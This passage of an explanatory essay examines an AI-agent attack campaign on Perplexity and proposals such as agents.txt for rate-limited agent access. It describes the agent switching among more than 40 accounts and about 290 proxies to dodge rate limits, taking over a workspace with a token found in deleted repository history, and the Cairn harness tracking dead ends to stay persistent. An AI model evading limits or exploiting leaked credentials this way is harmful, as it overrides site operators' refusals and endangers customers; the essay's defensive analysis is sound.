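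No person browses at 62 pages a second, so the speed proves automation, but not bad intent, since a badly written bulk download can be just as fast. The addresses requested are better evidence of intent, because a customer's program normally requests ones that exist, while this one tried thousands that its operator had made up. The search of the storage system averaged only one lookup every 14 seconds, which few rate limits would catch, but nearly every lookup was for a new name and every one failed.

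Limits on each account slowed the agent only briefly. NDTV Profit's *13 Minutes, 48,000 Requests* (2026) reports that the agent switched to new accounts when rate limits took effect. Over the whole campaign, it used more than 40 accounts and about 290 proxy addresses. If it had spread the 48,000 requests evenly over all those addresses, each would have sent about 13 requests a minute, well below a limit of 60 a minute, though the actual spread was probably less even.

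Each account showed only part of the attack. Perplexity connected the accounts through shared network addresses, email domains and the outside servers that the agent's probes tried to contact, according to Infobae's *Un programa de IA atacó a Perplexity durante dos semanas* (2026). A service could group accounts the same way to apply one limit to a whole campaign, but it would sometimes group strangers who share an office network or a popular email provider.

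According to Perplexity, the systems kept the attacker out by checking permission for every request and refusing to fetch links to internal addresses. Those checks don't depend on the number of requests. At another company, the same operation needed only one working token to take control of a customer's workspace, and it found that token in the deleted history of a code repository.

The attacker's software, an open-source tool called Cairn, also shows how a harness can make an agent more persistent. It keeps a shared record of what the agents have learned and uses it to assign new tasks. Help Net Security reports that the agents marked 37 lines of attack as dead ends and later used 19 of them as starting points for something new. A harness for ordinary work could use the same kind of record to stop any subagent from returning to a refused route.

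### Limits in place of blocks

Many sites now refuse AI agents altogether. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards an Agent-First Web* that an agent acting for a person should have the same access as that person, and that sites should limit its request rate instead of blocking it. The agent would state in each request who it is, whom it represents and what it intends to do. Sites would publish their rules in a file called agents.txt, with different terms for different purposes. The supplier might allow a customer's agent 60 requests a minute and an unknown agent five.

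This idea is attractive for site operators whose main worry is load, because it would give agents a legitimate way to continue and so less reason to disguise themselves. But it depends on honest declarations. Agents can misstate their purpose as easily as they can copy a User-Agent string, and even a signature wouldn't prove the stated purpose true. Naming the person behind each request would also reveal to every site who its readers are.

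Site owners have other reasons to refuse. A person who visits a page may see an advertisement or subscribe, while an agent only takes the text. Bandara and colleagues cite a mid-2025 Cloudflare figure that Anthropic's crawler fetched 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent back. That imbalance explains much of the anger, but the figure is for a crawler, not for agents fetching a page at someone's request. It also measures how little the sites got in return, not how much load they carried. Some owners object to the copying itself. The BBC sent Perplexity a legal letter accusing it of reproducing content without permission, according to TechRepublic's *Cloudflare Flags Perplexity for Internet Crawling Violations*.

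The principle of equal access is also weaker than it sounds. A site operator who lets people read any page assumes that nobody will read 10,000 in an afternoon. An agent with the same rights can do that, so the operator has to limit volume as well as speed. A shop may also turn away a customer's representative even if it would serve the customer. A graduated system can respect that choice only if one of its levels gives agents no access.

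Sites have difficulty enforcing a refusal. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) found that current automation can often get past widely used bot defences, because abusers can obtain the same signals of trust as ordinary users. Of the 350,174 popular landing pages examined, at least 35,786, or about 10%, carried one of four such defences. The true share of sites is higher because many use them only on login or checkout pages. A site that wants to keep agents out therefore still depends partly on the agents' developers, who can program their harnesses to treat a block page as a refusal and stop.
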